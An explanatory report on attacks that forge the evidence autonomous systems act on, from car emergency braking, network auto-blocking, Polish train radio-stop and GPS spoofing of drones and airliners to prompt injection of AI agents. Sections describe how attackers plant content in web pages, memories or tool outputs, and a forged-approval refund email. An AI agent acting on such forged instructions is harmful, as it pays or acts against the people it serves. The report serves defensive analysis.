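# Spoofing and injection attacks on the evidence that triggers autonomous action

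## Evidence, authority rules and false triggers

In a spoofing or injection attack on an autonomous system, an attacker tries to steer a machine without tampering with it, by forging the evidence it acts on, such as a radar echo, a satellite signal, a line in a log or a sentence in an email. The attacker gains most where the machine may act on such evidence without a person's approval. Network defences, cars, airliners and, most recently, AI agents (programs built around a language model that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a command line) are all allowed to do this to some extent, and researchers in each field have studied how an outsider might exploit it.

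### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example of autonomous action triggered by evidence. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule to make it compulsory on new light vehicles. The rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires the car to detect an imminent crash and then apply the brakes if the driver has not, or add force if the driver is braking too gently.

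The camera and the forward radar are the car's evidence channels. An evidence channel is any path by which information about the world reaches a machine, including a radio message, a log, a document or the output of a software tool. The instruction to brake once those sensors show an imminent crash is an authority rule, which permits or requires a machine to act without asking once specified evidence is present. The car is an evidence-gated agent, a machine or AI agent that has no power to act until an authority rule grants it.

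Such rules exist because there is too little time to ask a person before acting. One of NHTSA's tests sends a car at 80 km/h towards a steel plate of the kind that covers a trench at roadworks. The driver lifts off the accelerator no later than 2.1 seconds before the car would reach the plate, about 47 metres away, and in the runs with manual braking, brakes at 1.1 seconds, about 24 metres away. If the car asked the driver whether to brake in the second between those two points, the driver would have to hear the question, look up, judge the road and answer, and the car would still have to brake afterwards. Instead, the system gives a collision warning and then brakes if the driver does not respond. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths, and it expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year. The rule also forbids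 manufacturers to fit a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, with an exception for law enforcement.

Lack of time is also why airline pilots follow an onboard collision advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. With AI agents, human attention may be scarcer than time. An agent that rolls back a faulty software release at three in the morning could have minutes to spare but nobody awake to ask. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, goes further and lets evidence determine how much authority an agent has at any moment. A trading agent might be allowed to trade live under stated assumptions about volatility and liquidity. When a market disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent is restricted to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or only recommendations. Its authority can later grow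 back, up to a ceiling the owner has declared. Someone who could forge the evidence in that design would influence a whole range of later actions. Shajari's tests, run against a simulated broker, covered shrinking and recovering authority and stale orders, but not forged evidence.

Authority rules also misfire without any attacker. NHTSA worries that a car which brakes hard for nothing will cause the very rear-end crash that the system exists to prevent. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025), the agency reviewed 475 reports of unprompted braking in an investigation that covers 295,125 Hondas. Three of the reports indicated a crash. Honda's answer was that some customers may not have understood the system, and that its dealers could not reproduce the fault. Trucks have the same trouble. Land Line's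 *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 trucks in which a software default places the radar too far to the left on the vehicle, so that a slow or stationary object in the next lane can look like one dead ahead. An earlier NHTSA investigation, of Freightliner and Western Star trucks, began with 24 reports of crashes and one of a death. (The best-known "phantom braking" complaints, about Teslas, do not belong on this list: as *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* notes, those cars slowed under cruise control and driver assistance, and emergency braking had no part in it.)

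Some of these reports will be mistaken, but they still suggest what a forger could achieve, since the driver behind has no more warning of a forged obstacle than of a software fault. The two cases need separate names, so this report uses NHTSA's term, "false activation", for the accidental kind. A false trigger occurs when an authority rule fires because someone forged its evidence. A suppressed trigger occurs when a rule fails to fire because someone hid or contradicted genuine evidence.

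NHTSA's two tests cover only accidental false triggers, not deliberate attempts to fool the radar. One uses the steel plate, and in the other a car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. The agency calls the tests a baseline that is "by no means comprehensive". In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 and asked for data on false-positive braking. The delay would apply to the stricter performance standard; almost all light vehicles already have some form of the system as standard.

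### Who the attacker is

The attacker is a third party who can write to at least one evidence channel but controls neither the machine nor its rules. This definition excludes an intruder who breaks into a car's brake controller and commands a stop. That intruder doesn't need false evidence, and the owner can respond with ordinary computer security measures, such as patching the vulnerability and changing the keys. Those measures do much less against a forger, because the machine is working as its designers intended and only the evidence is false.

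Spoofing means sending a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a genuine one. Jamming means overwhelming a channel so that nothing can get through, without adding false content. The effect of jamming depends on what the rule requires when no signal arrives. A car that brakes only when it detects an obstacle won't brake if its sensor is jammed. Jamming alone can shut down a machine that is set to stop whenever a regular "all well" message stops arriving.

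Recent work on AI agents describes similar attackers but differs on how much they can reach. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), on agents that help run electricity grids, assumes an adversary who can alter one stream of measurements, such as the data from a cloud service that reports on small generators and batteries. This adversary knows the operator's grid model and measurements but cannot alter any other channel. *AIRGuard* (2026) assumes an attacker who can plant content in any channel that reaches the agent, from web pages to stored memories, and excludes only direct tampering with the protected policy and actions that bypass the agent. The attacker in *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) falls somewhere between these two. This attacker can write into callers' transcripts and incident reports and corrupt the output of one tool, but has no access to the model.

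A second, independent channel of evidence can contradict a forgery if the forger controls only one channel, but agreement among channels proves little if the forger can write to all of them. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* notes that a malicious change to a parameter and an honest mistake look identical in the evidence, so a safeguard has to handle both and cannot wait to establish motive.

### Forging presence and forging absence

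To cause a false trigger, an attacker usually has to forge the presence of something, whereas suppressing a trigger requires forging its absence. Which is harder depends on the channel, and the difference can be large.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how an enemy would have to spoof two speculative military devices in opposite ways. The first is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only when its sensors show that its owner is under attack. An enemy who wants the shield to stay locked during a real attack must make the sensors show no attack. The other device locks or destroys its owner's key assets once evidence shows that the owner has struck first. An enemy who wants to trigger it must fake evidence of a first strike.

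When evidence arrives as authenticated messages, whose source and integrity the receiver can check, Patell and Guest expect the absence of a message to be easier to fake than its presence. Jamming may be enough to stop a genuine message, whereas a false one has to pass the check. The reverse may be true for physical sensors such as radar or seismic detectors. An attacker can add an echo or a tremor to what a sensor picks up, but hiding a real one requires cancelling every trace of it for as long as it lasts. Patell and Guest hedge both claims with "may" and support them with reasoning, not measurements.

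Their shield also gives the owner an easily overlooked motive to forge an attack on itself, because the forgery would unlock the weapon for a first strike. An owner who cannot alter the rule but can write to the sensors poses practically the same threat as an outside attacker.

### When it is right to act on an alarm

How much forgery can an authority rule stand before its owner would do better to ignore the alarm? The answer needs two costs. Let C_FP be the cost of acting when there is no emergency (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of failing to act when there is one (a false negative). Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, given the alarm. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it does harm only if the alarm is false. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to

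p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold for acting should be lower when a miss does more harm relative to a false alarm. Yusuf and colleagues account for both harms in their benchmark for AI agents in emergency services. In their tests, a blanket instruction to be cautious led two of three models to miss every urgent case.

Suppose a machine watches for an emergency that occurs in 1 hour in 10,000. Its sensor detects 99% of real emergencies, and natural false alarms occur in 1 hour in a million. Over ten million hours there are 1,000 emergencies. The sensor detects 990 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so the probability p that an alarm is genuine is 99%. Under any reasonable weighting of the harm from responding to a false alarm against the harm from missing an emergency, the owner should not ignore such an alarm.

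If an attacker forges an alarm in 1 hour in 1,000, that adds 10,000 alarms over the same period. The 990 genuine alarms are now 990 out of 11,000, and p drops to 9%. The sensor is as sensitive as before and makes as few natural errors, so it would still do excellently in a laboratory test. p falls because the base rate of real emergencies is so low that even infrequent forgeries outnumber them.

Whether the machine should still act depends on the costs. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and 9% clears it. If a miss costs only 5 times as much, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and acting is wrong. The totals over ten million hours, with one needless action as the unit of cost, are these:

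| Cost of a miss | Act on every alarm, no attacker | Act on every alarm, with forgeries | Ignore all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 10,210 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 60 | 10,060 | 5,000 |

In the upper row, acting is still correct, but the owner's losses have grown almost fiftyfold, so a machine that follows the best available policy can still be a very good target. In the lower row, the best response is to disconnect the alarm, which leaves all 1,000 real emergencies unanswered. The attacker has suppressed real triggers using only forged signs of an emergency. The formula puts the switch to disconnecting at about one forgery in 2,000 hours when a miss carries a loss of 5, and about one in 500 hours when the loss is 20.

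### An attacker who picks the moment

Real attackers choose when to forge evidence, whereas the worked example assumes that forgeries occur at random times and at a fixed rate. A forged obstacle does little harm on an empty road and a great deal with a loaded truck close behind, so an attacker will wait for the truck. A false alarm at that moment does far more harm than average, which makes a threshold computed from averages too low.

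*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) treats this kind of problem as a game. The defender sets an alarm threshold, which determines both how long an attack goes undetected and how often false alarms occur. Given that threshold, the attacker starts at the time with the highest payoff. The best threshold minimizes the defender's loss when the attacker responds this way. The same order of moves applies to authority rules, because an attacker can often read them in a published standard or infer them by watching the machine.

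The rate of forgery also depends on the rule. Suppose a forgery costs the attacker k, a successful one gains the attacker G, and the machine acts on a fraction q of its alarms. Forging is worthwhile whenever q × G is greater than k. A machine that acts on every alarm therefore attracts every attacker whose gain exceeds the cost. Lowering q deters some of them, but it also leaves a fraction 1 − q of genuine alarms unanswered. The value of p in the formula therefore depends on the rule that the formula was meant to choose, and the owner cannot estimate it from last year's records alone.

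Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe a similar dilemma for AI agents, using an argument they call informal. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real, but the email would read the same if someone had made it up. A policy that accepts such statements also accepts forged ones, while a policy that rejects them blocks legitimate refunds, so no fixed policy stops every attack without also stopping some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the claim when it has to decide. If the agent could consult the department's own record of approvals, and the sender could not write to that record, the agent could tell the two emails apart.

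## Forged alarms against automatic responses, from 1998

Network security products had authority rules of this kind by the late 1990s. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of an attack, in the simplest case by searching for strings of characters that known attacks contain. Some of these systems only raised an alarm, but most commercial ones could also respond by closing the suspicious connection or changing the router's filters to discard everything from the attacker's address. The makers of one product, NetRanger, called this blocking "shunning" and made it a major feature.

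### Blocking the wrong address

To block an attacker, the system has to know that an attack is under way and which address it comes from. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that the address is often worthless as evidence. Whoever sends a packet, the small unit in which data crosses a network, also fills in the sender's address, and can fill in someone else's. Any reply then goes to the wrong place, but many attacks, such as a flood of packets, need no reply. An attacker can therefore send a recognisable attack under a third party's address, and the system will correctly detect the attack but block the third party.

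The victim in their example is a DNS server, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A network that blocks its own DNS servers loses most of its practical use of the internet, and the attacker does not have to break into anything.

Ordinary web connections are harder to forge because they open with a three-way handshake, in which the caller has to acknowledge the server's answer. A forger who never sees the answer will normally fail at that step. But the handshake protects the third party only if the detector ignores traffic sent without one. In one test of four systems, Ptacek and Newsham sent the text of a known attack without a handshake. RealSecure and NFR reported an attack, while NetRanger and SessionWall did not. Ptacek and Newsham did not go on to make a product block an innocent address, so that part of their case remains an argument. It is still a strong one, because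 it depends only on a forgeable address and a system that acts on it.

The more drastic the automatic response, the more harm a forger can do. A forger can break individual connections if the system only closes suspicious ones, but can cut off whole sites if it rewrites router filters. Routers also have limited room for filter entries, so an attacker who provokes enough blocks against nonexistent attackers can fill that space and leave the system unable to block a real one.

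Ptacek and Newsham concluded that automatic blocking "may do more harm than good". They advised operators not to react to attacks that anyone can easily forge, and to react to others only if the detector reconstructs connections very strictly. They also suggested a list of addresses that the system must never block, which none of the four products appeared to offer. However, an attacker who can pose as a listed machine becomes immune to the countermeasures. Filters at the edge of the network can reject outside packets that carry inside addresses, but they don't protect an outside party whose address the attacker forges.

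### A news agency and a city's sirens

Forged alarms have also set off responses outside network security. On 23 April 2013 intruders took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered as quickly once AP and the White House had denied the story. Many traders blamed programs that trade on headlines, though some of the selling will have been a reaction to the falling price alone.

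The intruders had no access to any trading firm's computers. They needed only a stolen password to post on a channel that those firms trusted. The recovery did not repay anyone who had sold near the bottom. Twitter introduced a second login step the following month, which made accounts harder to steal but did not change what a trading program would do with a single unconfirmed post.

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, someone set off the 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, Texas, which sounded on and off until about 1:20 a.m. City officials concluded that the culprit had imitated the radio signal that activates the sirens, not broken into the city's computers. The sirens could not distinguish the city's transmitter from another sending the same signal. Residents made about 4,400 calls to the emergency number that night, which delayed callers with real emergencies. The city had to switch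 the system off to silence the sirens, which left it temporarily without sirens for a real tornado. It then encrypted the signal.

### Emergency stops on Polish railways

Poland's railways use a radio signal called radio-stop, which triggers the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone began sending it without authority. More than 20 trains stopped around Szczecin, in the north-west, at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains by the end of the weekend.

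On the Sunday, police in the north-eastern city of Białystok arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer. Prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) quotes a deputy interior minister who saw the wider series of incidents as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, but also the security website Niebezpiecznik, which called them "pranks".

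Schneier (2023), in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes the researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who told WIRED that the radio signal that stops the trains has no encryption or authentication and can be sent with $30 of equipment. Descriptions of how to send it had been on Polish radio and train forums for years.

The track operator, PKP PLK, played down the disruption. In a statement carried in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*, its president said that misuse was fairly common, never endangered anyone and delayed passenger trains by anywhere from tens of seconds to 10–20 minutes. That range is hard to reconcile with the first night around Szczecin, when traffic took about two and a half hours to resume. On the Tuesday after the first weekend, 25 more trains had stopped by 1 p.m.

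### Should an emergency channel be open to everyone?

There is a respectable case for an emergency stop without authentication, because someone who sees a broken rail or a car on the line has to be able to stop the train at once, and a check that rejects a genuine warning could kill people. Commenters on Schneier's post compared such a stop to the red flags that children wave to stop a train in *The Railway Children*, and to school fire alarms, which anyone can set off.

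The costs support this up to a point. Suppose that missing a real emergency is 1,000 times as bad as stopping a train for nothing. By the threshold derived earlier, trains should brake as long as more than about one signal in 1,000 is genuine. Authentication, for its part, does good by removing forgeries and harm by occasionally rejecting a real alarm. If there are f forged signals for every genuine one, and the check wrongly rejects a fraction r of the genuine ones, then a check that stops every forgery is worthwhile when

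f × C_FP > r × C_FN.

If there are ten forgeries for each real alarm and the cost ratio is the same, the check must reject fewer than 1% of real alarms. That is a demanding but not absurd standard for old radios in bad weather.

Radio differs from flags and fire alarms because it can be abused from a distance. A person who waves a flag has to stand by the track, and a pupil who sets off a fire alarm has to be in the school, where someone may see who did it. This limits how often people abuse these alarms and how many one person can raise. Radio is just as open to abuse but lacks that limit. One of Schneier's commenters expected that large-scale abuse would lead railways to disable the automatic braking and drivers to ignore the signal, which would leave people in danger with no alarm.

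Openness also helped bystanders less than the argument implies, because a walker who finds a tree on the line is unlikely to be carrying a railway radio. Another commenter quoted a European technical document that describes sealed radio-stop buttons on trains and beside the track. The railway could let anyone press such a button without a password and have the equipment behind it sign the message to prove its own identity. Signing would not help against jamming, and, as the same commenter noted, an attacker could still press a trackside button, record the signed signal and send it again later. Rejecting the copy would require something like accurate clocks at both ends.

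PKP PLK's president said the system was necessary and had prevented many dangerous incidents, but he attributed its openness to outsiders to analogue technology rather than defending it as a way to let anyone raise the alarm. The company had planned to replace the equipment gradually, alongside a new digital radio network, because the change would cost about 200 million zloty, most of which the train companies would have to pay. After the August incidents, it decided to speed this up. The need to accept warnings from anyone explains why an emergency channel might be open, but in Poland the cost of replacing old equipment seems to explain better why it stayed open.

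Progress has been slow. Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that in 2024 the operator had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that can handle a modified signal that would be harder for outsiders to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Work on whether to adopt that signal was due to start only in 2025, and the train companies would have to agree to it. The old system can be switched off completely only once the digital network is running. That network covered about 1,600 km of line, out of some 13,800 km in the current project, and the ministry could give no completion date because the operator was in mediation with its contractor. Misuse continued in the meantime. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), describes the arrest of a man caught trying to halt a train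 in Lower Silesia, where dangerous railway incidents had been occurring since March 2024.

### Safety procedures that let an attacker in

A forged alarm can also do harm when the response to it is sensible and follows the plan. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) examine this danger in industrial plants, where a network of ordinary computers connects to a network of controllers that run pumps and valves. When a sensor appears to fail, staff follow a prescribed procedure, which may include connecting a diagnostic computer or putting a machine into maintenance mode. Either step can give an attacker new access.

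Engineers already use three kinds of diagram for parts of this problem. An attack graph shows which break-ins make further break-ins possible, a fault tree shows how small faults combine into large ones, and an event tree sets out the safety steps that follow a fault, each with a yes-or-no outcome. Podder and colleagues join the three by writing them all in terms of one set of true-or-false statements, such as "the workstation is connected" or "the pressure sensor has failed". The state of the plant, s, is the set of statements that are true at a given moment. An attack, fault or safety step can occur only if its preconditions are all in s. It then makes some statements true and others false, and the new state is

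s′ = (s \ removed) ∪ added.

A safety step can therefore add a statement that a later attack needs. Standard planning software can determine whether an intruder can cause a disaster by searching for a sequence of steps from the present state to the disaster. Podder and colleagues prove that the software's plans correspond exactly to the possible paths in the combined diagram.

Their case study is a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. The model contains 32 faults and about 190 safety steps. The researchers asked whether an intruder on the office network could rupture the reactor. When they left out the safety procedures, the planner found four attack steps that led to a pressure fault but no route from there to a rupture.

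With the procedures included, the planner found a route. A pressure sensor appears to fail, which raises an alarm. When an operator notices it, the procedure calls for someone to inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation that had been offline. Once staff connect the workstation, the intruder can reach it and use it to load a false pressure setting into the controller. Further faults follow, the protective systems fail and the reactor ruptures. The team replayed the route on virtual machines to check that its steps would work.

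Skipping the inspection would close this route by keeping the workstation offline, but it is a poor remedy because the inspection is meant to find faults in the controller. Podder and colleagues instead recommend isolating the workstation during the inspection or adding network controls around it. When they made the workstation unreachable in the model, the old plan failed at the step where the intruder looks for it.

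The attacker in this study can do more than forge evidence. In the model, the attacker starts with access to the office network and known software vulnerabilities to exploit, and uses both to cause the rupture. An outsider who could only forge evidence could still trigger the inspection with a false sensor reading, but would need an accomplice or a second attack to use the workstation.

Podder and colleagues also let their attacker corrupt the sensor feeds and displays that staff rely on during the procedure. But the planner fixes the outcome of every safety step before the search begins, so it cannot infer that a false display would lead an operator to skip a step. The researchers cover such cases by rerunning the search for different combinations of operator decisions, up to 64 for a procedure with six steps. The model also assumes that experts have listed every relevant connection and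 that nothing changes during the analysis. It assigns no probabilities, so it could show a plant manager that the route through the workstation exists, but not whether an attack by that route is more likely than the controller fault that the inspection is meant to catch.

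## Forged satellite navigation signals, from 2001

A receiver uses signals from the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation system, to calculate its position and speed. Other equipment then acts on the result. For example, an autopilot may correct its course, or a warning system may sound an alarm. A forger who wants a particular action has to choose the false position or speed that will produce it, whereas a forger of Poland's radio-stop signal only has to imitate a command.

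### How a receiver calculates its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. An error of one microsecond in the travel time makes the distance wrong by about 300 metres.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap one, and its error affects every measurement equally. The measured distance to satellite i is therefore

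ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. A position has three coordinates, so the receiver has four unknowns to find and needs at least four satellites.

If a forger delays all the signals by the same amount, only the clock term b changes, so the receiver's clock is wrong but the position it computes is still right. To shift the position, the forger has to change the delays relative to one another so that they match those at the false location. A single transmitter can send all the signals, because an ordinary receiver measures when they arrive but not which direction they come from.

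Nothing in the basic civil signal prevents forgery. Its format is an open public standard, without encryption or authentication, and most devices "blindly" trust what they receive, according to *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (Clausnitzer, 2024), a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). (GNSS is the general term for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts.) The armed forces have a separate, encrypted signal. Genuine signals are also easy to overpower. *Hacking Drones* (Wesson and Humphreys, 2013) compares their strength at the ground to the light of a 50-watt bulb 22,000 kilometres away.

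### Taking over a receiver

Each satellite transmits a known code. The receiver shifts its own copy of the code until it matches the incoming signal, which gives the signal's arrival time. A tracking loop then keeps the two aligned as the satellite and the receiver move.

A careful spoofer can take over this loop without interrupting it. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) calls this soft spoofing. The forged signal starts weak and aligned with the genuine one, so the receiver's calculations don't change. The spoofer raises the power until the loop follows the forged signal, and only then gradually shifts that signal's timing. The calculated position drifts away from the true one with no break in reception.

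Hard spoofing does not first align the forged signal with the real one, so the forged signal initially acts like jamming and the receiver loses the satellites. The receiver then takes tens of seconds to search for them again and lock onto the stronger, forged signals. Some earlier researchers thought this loss of signal would reveal the attack. Noh and colleagues disagree, because drones often lose GPS between tall buildings and their designers treat the loss as routine.

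In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) consider a receiver completely captured once every forged signal is at least ten times as powerful as its genuine counterpart, or once every forged signal has moved two microseconds (about 600 metres) away from its genuine counterpart. At that separation, the two signals no longer overlap in the receiver's matching process.

Capturing the receiver may not be enough to capture a drone, which usually has other sensors. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) therefore consider a drone captured only if the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and velocity. They also distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, in which the spoofer tries to avoid detection by both the receiver and the software that combines its output with data from the other sensors.

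### From a warning to a falling drone

The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center described the threat of spoofing in a 2001 report on transport's dependence on GPS. According to Wesson and Humphreys, policy makers and manufacturers largely ignored the threat for a decade, perhaps because an attack seemed too unlikely. In 2008 Humphreys and colleagues built a portable spoofer that could align its signals with the genuine ones, and by 2012 an improved version had captured every civil receiver they tested.

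On 19 June 2012 the team, by then at the University of Texas, tested the device on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to do so. The drone was an unmodified Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter about 1.5 metres long, of a kind police forces used. It hovered on autopilot about 18 metres above the ground, with the spoofer on a hilltop about 620 metres away.

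The forged signals captured the receiver almost instantly. The operators then made the drone register a false upward velocity. Its autopilot, trying to hold a constant height, flew the drone down towards the desert. A safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground, as WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports.

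The drone's software ignored the height that GPS supplied. It used vertical speed from GPS to predict the drone's next height, then corrected the prediction with an altimeter. A false speed could get past that correction even if the altimeter worked perfectly. As an invented example, suppose the software makes ten predictions a second and each time removes 1% of the gap between its prediction and the altimeter reading. A false climb of 2 metres per second adds 0.2 metres to each prediction. The error grows until each correction also removes 0.2 metres, which happens when the gap reaches 20 metres. An autopilot trying to hold 18 metres would then fly the drone into the ground.

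The Texas team achieved only short-term control. Once the spoofer has captured the receiver, the autopilot can no longer correct its own mistakes, so the attacker has to correct them and must know the drone's true position to within metres at all times. Shepard and colleagues considered it easy to make a drone crash but difficult to steer it precisely. In their field test, Kerns and colleagues likewise achieved "rudimentary control" and caused navigation errors that made the drone crash.

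Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build such a spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated work. A cheap commercial signal simulator could not take over a receiver as smoothly, but it would be enough to confuse a drone's navigation.

### The drone that Iran captured

The Texas team had become interested in drones because of an incident six months earlier. In December 2011 a CIA surveillance drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel, went missing over Iran and then appeared on Iranian television almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer said that his side had jammed the drone's radio link to its American operators, which made it head home to Afghanistan on autopilot, guided only by GPS. He said false coordinates then led it to land in Iran.

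Shepard and colleagues called the claim "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using the encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to forge. They also reported a conjecture that would make the claim plausible. If the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signals, the Iranians could have jammed the military signals and forged the civil ones. Nobody outside the programme could say whether it had such a fallback, and neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the loss.

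The White Sands tests showed that a spoofer could bring down a small civil drone at close range, but not that anyone had led a military one to a landing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) said that the Iranian case had underscored the fear of spoofing but not proven it. A later review, *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, describes the claim as unverified. The drone's good condition fits the engineer's story, but it might also fit a malfunction that ended in a soft landing.

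### Fail-safe modes as a way in

The engineer's account, true or not, describes a plausible way to attack a drone's safety rules. Operators commonly program a drone to return to base if it loses its radio link for more than, say, 30 seconds. As Wesson and Humphreys point out, that rule works only if the drone's navigation still works. An attacker who jams the link therefore replaces a human operator, who might notice something odd, with a rule that relies on evidence that can be forged.

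Drones also have fail-safe modes for the loss of GPS. Noh and colleagues examined these modes in four consumer models and found a way to exploit each. The last column shows how far the drones strayed from the direction the researchers intended in field experiments and simulations.

| Drone | When GPS fails | When a signal returns | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | Under 20° |
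| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its planned route | Under 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Hovers without GPS | Does not go back to GPS automatically | Under 9° |

The two DJI drones accepted any signal that looked like GPS returning, including a forged one. Once they were using the forged signal to hover, they tried to cancel any movement it indicated, so a false drift to the east sent them west. The Parrot drone resumed its route, and when a forged signal placed it well off that route, it turned to try to rejoin it.

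The 3DR Solo was harder to exploit because it compared its GPS velocity with the velocity expected from its motion sensors ten times a second, and stopped using GPS after more than ten errors. The researchers had to choose false positions that would not set off this check. However, an attacker who only wants to stop the drone from finishing its flight can set off the check on purpose.

It is hard to write a good rule for when a drone should trust GPS again after losing it. A drone that trusts the first signal to return may be following a forged one, but refusing to trust GPS again would strand it whenever tall buildings blocked the signal. The designers of the DJI and Parrot drones had accidental loss in mind, and their rule is sensible for that case.

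Noh and colleagues wanted to help defend airports and military bases against drones. Jamming a drone that carries explosives may leave it hovering over its target, whereas spoofing could lead it away. Noh and colleagues criticised Kerns and colleagues for using too simple a model of a drone, one without fail-safe modes, and for a steering method that kept changing the drone's direction. They also describe a 2015 demonstration in which Huang and Yang spoofed a DJI drone's GPS position to fall inside a no-fly zone, falsely triggering a rule meant to protect the public and forcing the drone to land.

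Jamming can have fatal results even without forged signals. In May 2012 a 150-kilogram Schiebel reconnaissance drone in South Korea crashed into its control station, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. Wesson and Humphreys think North Korean GPS jamming most likely began the chain of events, which also included operator mistakes.

### False terrain warnings in airliners

An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit something, it sounds a "Pull up" warning. Procedures require the pilots to respond by climbing, so the warning works much like an authority rule, except that a person carries out the action.

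A false position can make an aircraft appear to be among mountains hundreds of kilometres away. In *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots* (Quemener, 2024), a Boeing 777 pilot described an aircraft leaving Beirut whose systems placed it at the level of the Alps. Other pilots had received warnings to pull up while cruising far above any mountain.

The first cases were accidents. FAA slides (2016) list false ground proximity alerts in Germany in May 2010, caused by a device that rebroadcasts GPS signals, for example inside a building. This is a form of replay, because the signals are genuine but transmitted from the wrong place. A receiver that picks them up calculates the position of the device's antenna instead of its own.

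Armed forces and groups linked to them now aim spoofing mostly at drones and missiles, according to *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). Airliners are seldom the target, but they receive the same signals when they pass. By November 2023, false "Pull up" warnings in cruise were common enough for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to list them in a safety bulletin (EASA, 2023). The July 2024 revision added that some pilots had reacted with steep climbs without coordinating with controllers. The latest revision, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (EASA, 2026), extends the warning to descent, approach and landing.

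The trouble can outlast the forged signal. Clausnitzer describes aircraft that leave the affected area, pick up genuine GPS again and seem to recover, until alerts begin because some systems have not corrected themselves. OpsGroup's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* reports false terrain alerts hours after the spoofing. In data from about 370,000 flights, IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. (IATA is the main trade association of the world's airlines.)

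Nobody has a reliable count of spoofed flights. According to IATA (2026), reports of spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025 and reports of jamming by 67%, but these figures depend on pilots filing reports. IATA also collects recordings from aircraft, which show how often they lost GPS for any reason. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, but only to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These recordings don't yet identify spoofing, and IATA is working on a measure that would.

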